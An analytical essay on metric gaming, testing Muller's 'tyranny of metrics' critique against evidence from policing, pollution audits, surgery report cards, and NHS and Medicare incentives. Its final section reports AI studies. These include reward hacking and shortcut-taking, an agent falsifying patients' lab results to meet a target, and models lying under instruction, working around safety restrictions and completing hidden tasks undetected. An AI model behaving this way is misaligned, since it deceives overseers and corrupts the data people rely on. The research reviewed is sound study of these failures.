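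**Smooth rewards** rise steadily with performance, so they give nobody a special reason to finish just inside a limit, where Gujarat's auditors reported so many factories. But they also pay for every false unit, so a clinic paid for each birth can gain by inventing one more, however many it has already reported. Smooth penalties can also weaken a standard. Gujarat's regulator punished factories more severely the further they were over the limit. Factories slightly over it therefore had little to fear, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed when auditing improved.

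**Professional norms.** Staff who take pride in accurate records may resist pressure to falsify them, even where no auditor will look. HMICFRS found that police forces with good recording had leaders who insisted on it. But a force that gets a good grade is likely to credit its leaders, so this is weak evidence that leadership was the cause. Training can change how staff behave. In Rajasthan, training a police station's whole staff, mostly in how to deal with the public, raised the share of satisfied crime victims by 15 to 19 percentage points. The trial did not test whether better habits survive strong pressure to cheat. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly on one set of factories than on another during the same months, so their honesty depended heavily on the arrangement they worked under.

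The table compares the safeguards by the kind of gaming or neglect that each one makes harder.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independently paid auditors, with re-checks | False readings that please a client | Running cleaner on audit days; colluding with the re-checkers |
| Automatic recording | Altering the figures by hand | Switching off the sensor; moving pollution to where there is none |
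| Decoys | Turning people away | Registering a case and then ignoring it |
| Repeated inspection | Leaving out or wrongly cancelling cases | Lapses between visits; recording too much |
| Several measures | Neglecting work that a single measure leaves out | Gaming whichever measure is easiest |
| Vague or changing measures | Preparing only for what will count | Falsifying all the records; guessing or leaking the measure |
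| Smooth rewards | Bunching just inside a limit | Inventing extra cases |
| Professional norms | Cheating that colleagues would condemn | Cheating that colleagues accept |

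## How well does the evidence support the "tyranny of metrics" critique?

Auditors, decoys and inspections all cost money, and some critics think organisations would do better to measure and reward less. The best known, the historian Jerry Muller, describes in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) a "metric fixation" that leads organisations to replace experienced judgement with standardised numbers and then reward or punish people by them. He considers this fixation "often counterproductive". His argument includes four testable claims.

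| Claim | Muller's reasoning | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming is pervasive | People manipulate a number when their pay or reputation depends on it | How common gaming is, and how much of the reported gain is false |
| Measurement displaces judgement | Numbers look objective, so managers trust them over experienced staff | Whether people decide differently, and worse, because of the numbers |
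| Costs often exceed benefits | Collecting data takes staff time, and each extra measure reveals less | The net effect across many schemes |
| Rewards make the harm worse | Staff learn from data they use themselves but game data that others use against them | The same measure with and without a reward |

Muller thinks measurement can help. He praises a project that cut infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein, by 66%. Hospitals in the project adopted a five-step checklist and sent monthly infection rates to the heads of their intensive care units. He also accepts that CompStat probably helped to reduce crime, and that paying for output can work in repetitive jobs such as replacing windscreens. He even praises Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system that ties about 20% of its doctors' pay to goals such as lower costs and better care. Muller thinks this works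 because doctors help to set the measures and evaluate the results.

These concessions make his position more reasonable but harder to test. He defines metric fixation as holding on to certain beliefs about measurement despite their bad consequences, so a scheme that works cannot be an example of it. A fair test has to cover performance management in general, including schemes that worked.

### What a collection of cases can show

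Most of the book consists of case studies from fields such as schools, medicine, policing and the army. Muller calls them "suggestive rather than definitive". They include some successes, but he chose most of them to illustrate failures. Undark's *Measure for Measure* (2018), a review of the book, says parts of it rely too much on anecdotes.

Cases like these can prove that a harm happens and show how, but not how often. If a writer finds 30 disasters among 1,000 organisations that set targets, readers can't tell from those cases whether there were 50 disasters in all or 500. Scandals are also easier to find than successes because journalists and auditors write about them.

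A true story about gaming can also give the wrong impression of a whole scheme. Muller writes that England's four-hour emergency target succeeded "at least on the surface", then describes hospitals keeping patients waiting in ambulances. Some hospitals did that, but the best study of the policy estimates that the target saved thousands of lives in a year.

Muller does cite systematic research on medicine. A Dutch review found no consistent evidence that publishing hospitals' results improved care, and a RAND report found that the better-designed studies of performance pay were less likely to detect significant improvements. He reasonably argues that such findings deserve extra weight because many people who study medical metrics have careers that depend on metrics being useful. But these studies mostly found little or no benefit, so they are better evidence that rewards are oversold than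 that they do damage.

### The average effect

*The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016), a meta-analysis, converted 2,188 estimates from 49 studies to a common scale and averaged them. It found that performance management had a small positive effect on average. The effect was substantially larger in systems that followed good management practice, and two or three times as large according to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016). The summary's examples of good practice included training, support from leaders, voluntary adoption and a focus on the organisation's mission. How an organisation ran its system mattered more consistently than what type of organisation it was, such as a police force or a hospital.

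This is evidence against the idea that performance management usually does serious harm. It is weaker evidence against Muller's claim that it "often" does, because the average effect can be positive even when many schemes fail. If six schemes in ten raise performance by 3 points and the other four lower it by 2, the average is a gain of 1 point, even though 40% of the schemes do harm.

The average is also only as reliable as the 49 studies' outcome measures. If a study used the same figures that officials were judged on, gaming would look like improvement. Organisations that train their staff and have committed leaders may also be better run in other ways, so good practice may not explain all of the larger effect.

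Other reviews broadly agree with Gerrish. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (George and van der Wal) pooled 48 estimates from 13 studies of public administration and found a small positive effect that varied by type of outcome and region. *7 observations from a literature review on performance measurement* (Van der Kolk) draws on 20 years of surveys in the public sector and concludes that much depends on how an organisation uses its measures.

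The reviews are less clear about who should choose the measures. Muller wants the staff who do the work to help develop them, and Gerrish's finding about voluntary systems fits that advice. But a Welsh evidence review, PPIW's *Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, found that measures imposed on a whole field seem to work best, provided there are enough similar organisations to compare.

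Muller's worry that rewards favour whatever is easy to count also has some support. *Performance management practices in public sector organizations* (2008) surveyed 93 Dutch public bodies and found that those using incentives did better on the quantity of their work but not on its quality. A survey like this cannot show that the incentives caused the difference.

### Surgeons' report cards

Around 1990, New York and then Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. Deaths after surgery fell in New York, but Muller points out that they fell just as much in Massachusetts, which published nothing. The published rates also left out patients whom surgeons had declined to operate on.

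Turning away the sickest patients can lower a surgeon's published death rate while causing more deaths overall. Suppose a surgeon operates on 190 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very sick ones, of whom 20% die. That is 5.8 expected deaths among 200 patients, a rate of 2.9%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the published rate falls to 2%. But if 40% of those ten die without surgery, expected deaths among all 200 patients rise from 5.8 to 7.8.

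Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after the two states introduced report cards. The report cards led surgeons to choose healthier patients, but also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards increased the use of medical resources and made patients' health worse overall, especially among the sickest.

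New York adjusted its death rates for how ill each surgeon's patients were, which should have reduced the incentive to turn people away. But the adjustment could use only recorded risks, and a surgeon may see others. The study covers only the early years, so it cannot show whether the report cards did more good later, for example by driving out bad surgeons. It is still the strongest medical evidence for Muller's critique, because it uses a comparison group and includes patients who never had an operation.

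### Paying family doctors in England

In 2004 the NHS began paying family doctors according to more than a hundred indicators, such as whether they controlled their patients' blood pressure. *Performance management that works* (Greener, 2017) looks for lessons in this scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, and in one other claimed success.

Pay for performance in English primary care had mixed early results. *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell et al., 2009) found that care for asthma and diabetes improved faster at first, but progress then slowed. By 2007, unrewarded aspects of care had got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease. Patients also became less likely to see the same doctor each time.

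Under England's pay-for-performance scheme, doctors could exclude patients from the calculations, for example if someone refused treatment or was too ill to benefit. Doran and colleagues (2008), in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, found little evidence that doctors widely used these exclusions to game the scheme, although it could have been easy to do so. The typical practice excluded only about 5% of patients.

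In 2014 the NHS stopped paying for performance on some of the indicators, which allowed researchers to study what effect the payments had. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin et al., 2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their payments with six that kept them, using records from more than 2,800 practices. Performance fell on all 12 and changed little on the other six.

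| Indicator that lost its payment | Change in recorded performance |
|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | −62 points |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | −12 points |
| Cholesterol control in patients with heart disease | −11 points |

A doctor has to record lifestyle advice by hand, while test results usually enter the record automatically. Much of the 62-point drop may therefore have come from doctors who still gave advice but stopped recording it, or who had earlier recorded advice they barely gave. The drops of 11 and 12 points are better evidence that care itself got worse. The payments seem to have led to some real improvement in care and a lot of extra documentation.

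It is less certain that the scheme saved lives. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK* (Ryan et al., 2016) compared Britain with other rich countries and found no significant fall in deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted.

### Penalties for readmissions

In 2012, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals if too many of their patients were readmitted within 30 days of going home. Readmissions fell, but researchers disagree about why.

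Some suspected that hospitals were holding returning patients "under observation" instead of formally admitting them. Muller reports that observation stays rose by 96% between 2006 and 2013, and that this accounted for about half the fall in readmissions. But he also cites a later analysis, which found that the hospitals whose readmissions fell were not the ones that used observation more.

Changes in record-keeping are another possible explanation. Medicare adjusts each hospital's readmission rate for how ill its patients appear to be. If 20 patients return and Medicare expected 20, the ratio is 1. If the hospital lists more of each patient's illnesses, Medicare may expect 22, and the ratio falls to 0.91 even though the same number return. Ody and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that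 new billing standards had allowed hospitals to list more diagnoses at about the time the programme began. When they accounted for this, the apparent improvement shrank by 48%. The extra diagnoses may have been correct, so the hospitals were not necessarily gaming the measure.

The dispute about deaths is more serious, because a hospital that avoids readmitting people might turn away someone who needs a bed. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not heart attack. They found no significant link between the programme and deaths within 45 days of admission. Khera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths among patients with heart failure were already rising before the programme began, and that the rise did not speed up when it started.

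Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker penalties. The penalties explained about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. Roughly half of that effect came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Gupta also found that the penalties reduced deaths, so they probably helped patients overall, despite the selective admissions.

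The penalties may still have been unfair. By 2015 about three-quarters of the hospitals in the programme had been fined. Muller notes that the fines fell disproportionately on hospitals in poor areas and on teaching hospitals, which tend to treat harder cases.

### Verdicts on the four claims

**Gaming is pervasive.** The evidence supports this claim in the sense that some people will game almost any measure with a reward attached. Police, bankers, teachers and hospital managers have all done it. But Muller's warning that anything measured and rewarded "will be gamed" does not indicate how much gaming to expect. Teachers altered test answers in about one in twenty Chicago classrooms, and at least about two-thirds of the reported fall in England's long hospital waits was real.

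Higher stakes often increase gaming, which supports the critique's claim that rewards make the harm worse, but they can also increase real work. When English family doctors lost their performance payments, their patients' care seems to have got worse. Scotland put less pressure on its hospital managers than England did, and its patients waited longer. Removing the rewards doesn't guarantee success either. The IBM Center for The Business of Government notes that studies have typically found that measuring performance does little by itself. The central-line project did much better, but its hospitals also had a proven checklist to follow.

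**Costs often exceed benefits.** This is true of some schemes, including the early surgeons' report cards and probably Wells Fargo's sales quotas. The average effect on performance is positive, which makes the claim doubtful as a general rule but doesn't settle it, because a gain in performance may not be worth the staff time it took. Muller cites an estimate that American health care spends $190 billion a year on administering measurement and related activities, but nobody has a matching estimate of the benefits.

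**Measurement displaces judgement.** England's four-hour target is the clearest example, because it led doctors to admit patients who probably did not need a bed. The same target appears to have reduced deaths, so overriding a professional's judgement is not always harmful. In the American federal government, by contrast, only about a third of managers make much use of performance information, according to official reports that the IBM Center cites. If the rest ignore it, it does not displace their judgement, but the effort of collecting it is wasted.

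Judgement is also fallible. In an experiment that the IBM Center describes, Martin Baekgaard and Søren Serritzlew showed 1,784 Danish citizens figures on complications after hip operations at two hospitals. People correctly identified the better hospital when the two were labelled "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", but when the labels were "public" and "private", many thought the public hospital had more complications even though the figures showed the reverse. Citizens may be easier to mislead than hospital managers, but the result is a reason to doubt that experienced people would decide more fairly without clear numbers.

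### What the reviews may miss

Muller's best reply is that researchers seldom measure the harms that worry him most. A meta-analysis can pool only recorded outcomes, and few studies record whether colleagues still help one another or whether the most inventive staff have left. Muller gives the example of the intelligence analysts who found Osama bin Laden after years of work. Measured by results at any point before then, their productivity would have been zero. He also repeats a story from Donald Berwick, a former head of Medicare, who asked a hospital's chief executive whether a manager there would give up resources to help another department. The executive said yes, "if he were crazy", because managers' bonuses depended on their own budgets.

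Research gives this reply some support. *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems* (Franco-Santos and Otley, 2018) concludes that the design of these systems often has unintended effects, some of them profound. English patients lost some continuity with their family doctors, which researchers noticed only because they had asked about it.

But unmeasured effects can also be good. When Indian teachers earned bonuses for maths and language, their pupils also improved in other subjects, which a study that tested only the rewarded subjects would have missed. Researchers who looked for damage to motivation, for example among health workers paid for results, have not always found it. Muller goes furthest beyond the evidence when he asks whether a culture of metrics has contributed to economic stagnation, because he offers no estimate of the effect.

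Researchers could test much of Muller's reply in future trials by asking staff in confidence whether they trust their managers and share what they know, and then tracking who leaves. Muller would have little reason to object to such a survey, since nobody's pay would depend on the answers.

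## How would the balance shift under stronger optimizers?

Muller's cases and most of the evidence against his view concern people, who get tired, run out of ideas and fear for their jobs. A stronger optimizer is any person, organisation or AI system that finds more ways to raise a measure, both honest and dishonest. A hospital becomes a slightly stronger optimizer when it hires a team of analysts, and an AI system that can try thousands of strategies overnight may be a much stronger one.

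In the earlier incentive model, where an agent chooses how much real work and how much gaming to do, extra ability can shift the balance either way. In the table, the stakes stay at 4, and the stronger agent finds both real work and gaming three times as easy as the ordinary one does (a = b = 3). The last column assumes, as before, that each unit of gaming does half a unit of harm.

| Agent | Ceiling on real work | Expected penalty | Real work | Gaming | Real share | Net benefit |
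|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 2 |
| Stronger | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Stronger | 12 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 67% | 9 |
| Stronger and harder to catch | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 22% | −2.25 |
| Stronger and harder to catch | 12 | 0.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 53% | 6.75 |

If the ceiling on real work stays at 3, all the extra ability goes into gaming and the net benefit disappears. If the agent also discovers honest methods that raise the ceiling to 12, its real share exceeds the ordinary agent's. In the last row, the real share is lower than the ordinary agent's but the net benefit is more than three times as large, so a falling real share alone doesn't justify rejecting a stronger optimizer.

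The outcome depends on whether the agent's ability at gaming or at real work grows faster. With a ceiling of 12 and a penalty of 2, an agent that was six times better at gaming but only three times better at real work would have a real share of 50%. A high enough expected penalty would still stop the gaming, but an agent good at gaming is probably also good at avoiding detection, which lowers the expected penalty.

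### Omitted goals and extreme errors

The incentive model leaves out effort substitution. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose instructions mention only some of the things its owner values. Everything the owner values competes for the same resources, so the robot takes resources from whatever the instructions omit.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The owner cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but tells the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes no amount can fall below zero.

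| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps this owner at first but does harm if it goes further. A human team might stop partway because each further gain takes more effort, while a stronger optimizer is more likely to continue until it can't improve the measure any more.

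Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if the omitted things can get bad enough and gains in one thing cannot keep making up for ever larger losses in another. The proof also assumes that the instructions never change. An owner can avoid the loss by telling the robot to leave unmentioned things alone, or by updating the instructions as conditions change, for example by adding well-being once it starts to fall. But updating works only if somebody notices the fall, and community well-being is the hardest of the four to measure.

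A measure can also go wrong because it contains errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true value plus error, and shows that the effect of optimizing it depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. Suppose a council ranks thousands of road-repair crews by score. If the only errors are timings that are off by a few minutes, the crews at the top will mostly be good ones. If a clerk occasionally types an extra zero, the crews at the top will be there because of typing errors, and will be no better than average. A stronger optimizer searches a longer list, so it is more likely to find the typing errors.

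Errors in a measure are "heavy-tailed" if extreme ones are relatively common and "light-tailed" if errors quickly become very rare as their size increases. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, harder optimization can keep increasing true value. When errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an enormous measured reward without becoming more useful, which is an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

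Kwa and colleagues tested two small AI models that score other models' answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they think errors in practice probably depend on true value. If the easiest way to gain a large error is to do worse work, light tails offer much less protection.

### Early experiments

The scoring models that Kwa and colleagues tested are called reward models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train a chatbot to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when that chatbot training goes too far. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate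 it.

As they pushed for higher scores on an imitation, true quality first rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the results fitted this formula:

True gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Gao and colleagues point out that bell-shaped errors unrelated to quality could not produce this fall. With such errors, true quality would keep rising, though more slowly than the score.

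Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better results. A chatbot five times the size gained less from the training because it started out better. Its true quality peaked at about the same point, and the gap between its score and its true quality was about the same, so greater size alone did not make the chatbot exploit the reward model more.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed measures in four simulations and trained agents of different abilities on them. For five of the measures, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

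One agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Suppose 20 cars are already on the motorway. If the joining car slows everyone to 50 miles an hour, the average is 50. If it stops on the slip road and the others do 60, the average of all 21 cars is 57. Smaller agents merged, but larger ones learned to stop because that gave a higher reward, which left the passenger stranded. Tests of only the smaller agents would not have revealed this problem.

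In a simulated epidemic, however, a larger agent made a real improvement by imposing restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse on the true goal only because that goal included the political backlash from restricting people before they could see the danger. In an aeroplane game, more capable agents did better on both the measure and the true goal.

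Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how much feedback a given amount of optimization needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They used a much larger model as the standard of true quality and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far developers allow the chatbot to move from its starting point (the square of Gao and colleagues' d). This rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports twice as much optimization but raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%. The number of comparisons therefore has to grow enormously to keep up with a stronger optimizer. The proof assumes that people choose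 the comparisons without knowing which answers are good, so auditors who can focus on suspicious cases may do better.

### Language models that need to sell or hit targets

More recent experiments use language models on tasks closer to those in offices and markets. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A panel of 20 simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning messages and the panel's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful, but the panel could reward false claims and nobody penalised them.

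| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

El and Zou describe Qwen's result on social media as a 189% increase in disinformation, which is correct but means about three more false posts per hundred. Even if each of those posts turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only about 3 of the 7.5 points by which Qwen's win rate exceeded 50%. The rest must have come from better writing or from manipulation that this count leaves out. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable.

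The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment did not test whether buyers would have been happy with the product.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents explicit rules and a performance indicator that conflicted with them. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25, which made all 55 appear eligible.

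In an updated version of the test, 12 models committed serious violations in 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 63% (Grok 4.20) of their runs, and most did so in at least a quarter. Many models broke the rules without an explicit order to reach the indicator, when the prompt only mentioned that a good result would help. The setting also made a large difference. Models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in under 5% when doing almost the same analysis for a grant renewal.

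Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios to make rules and targets conflict, so these rates do not predict how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The agents' situation was closer to that of Wells Fargo's bankers, who also could not meet their goals honestly.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on tasks they could complete honestly, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, and recorded how often they took an illegitimate shortcut, which developers call "reward hacking". The harder versions took about twice as many steps to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

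| Model | Tasks completed | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate of gaming rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models in the study, as the incentive model predicts when real work becomes harder and gaming stays as easy as before.

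Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 often took shortcuts, so a model's ability does not determine how much it games. Training probably matters more. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero began as the same system, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by trial and error from rewards. Their training also differed in other ways, so Thaman does not attribute the whole difference in their gaming to the rewards.

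### Do newer models game less?

Some newer models commit more violations than their predecessors. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios. Violations fell in five families and rose in four, but only two of the changes were statistically significant, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40% to 63%, and that of OpenAI's GPT from 6% to 21%. In three other families, violations became clearly less severe, though not clearly less frequent.

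Cheating fell in other tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of a report that Anthropic published about its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, gives results for coding problems that have no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were instructed not to cheat, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. In the incentive model, real work can't succeed on an impossible problem, so any reported success is false. The temptation to cheat is strongest on such problems, and an agent that admits failure has resisted it.

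Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports mixed results. The model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to lie when the harm seems low. In real use, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, always to finish the user's task. Anthropic has reasons to present its own product well, although it does disclose the setbacks.

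Selecting for a high score does not always encourage gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote the software they run on, with versions kept or discarded according to a numerical grade. The researchers then measured reward hacking on a type of programming task that was not used in the selection. The rate fell from 55% in the first agent to 39% and then 32% in later ones, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the fall. It may have happened because better agents needed shortcuts less often.

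### Cheaper checking

AI can also help evaluators prevent gaming. When Thaman tightened the checks on the tasks, for instance by verifying each step and protecting the grading files, shortcuts fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. Models still completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, so they could mostly do the work without shortcuts. Thaman expects such gains to shrink as models find subtler shortcuts, unless the checks keep improving.

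AI systems can do some of the checking. Li and colleagues had four models read every run in full, and in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four agreed on whether a serious violation had occurred. No human confirmed their verdicts, so the models could have made the same mistakes. When the researchers later asked models to judge their own actions, seven of the eleven that had broken rules identified at least 82% of their violations as unethical. A model that games a measure may therefore still be useful for detecting gaming.

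Checks like these could also catch human gaming. An AI system could compare every police report with its crime label each night, which would greatly increase the chance of catching an officer who downgrades crimes. It would not find a crime that nobody wrote down, so police would still need decoys and recordings of calls.

The people and systems under inspection will also have AI, so AI inspection helps only if it improves faster than their ability to evade it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In the incentive model, harder monitoring would mean a lower expected penalty, and the real share was lowest when the expected penalty was low.

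### How far the human cases transfer

Gaming increases when honest success is difficult and checking is weak, and this pattern seems to transfer best. It appeared among Colombian soldiers, at Chinese power plants, and in Thaman's harder tasks.

Deterrence transfers less well to AI models. A banker who sees colleagues lose their jobs for forging accounts can decide not to forge one. An AI model acquires most of its habits in training, which strengthens whatever behavior scored well, including gaming that nobody noticed. Training is therefore more like promoting employees on their reported results, which may reward a cheat, than like punishing them. A developer who trains a model on poorly checked results risks making that mistake many thousands of times.

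Human organisations also contain both honest and dishonest people. Most Chicago teachers did not alter answer sheets, which limited the damage to the city's average. If a single AI model did the same job everywhere, a fault in it could affect every classroom at once. But a correction would spread just as widely, and testers could try the model on thousands of invented cases before anyone relied on it. These tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

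The human evidence also helps predict where a stronger optimizer would find real improvements. Safelite's fitters had hours to spare, and a better plan for stationing ambulances could get crews to patients sooner. Ingenuity can make better results possible in work like this. But a crowded hospital needs beds and many African clinics need equipment, and clever planning cannot fully replace either. If managers there give an AI system a demanding target and no new resources, it will probably use much of its extra ability to manipulate the figures.
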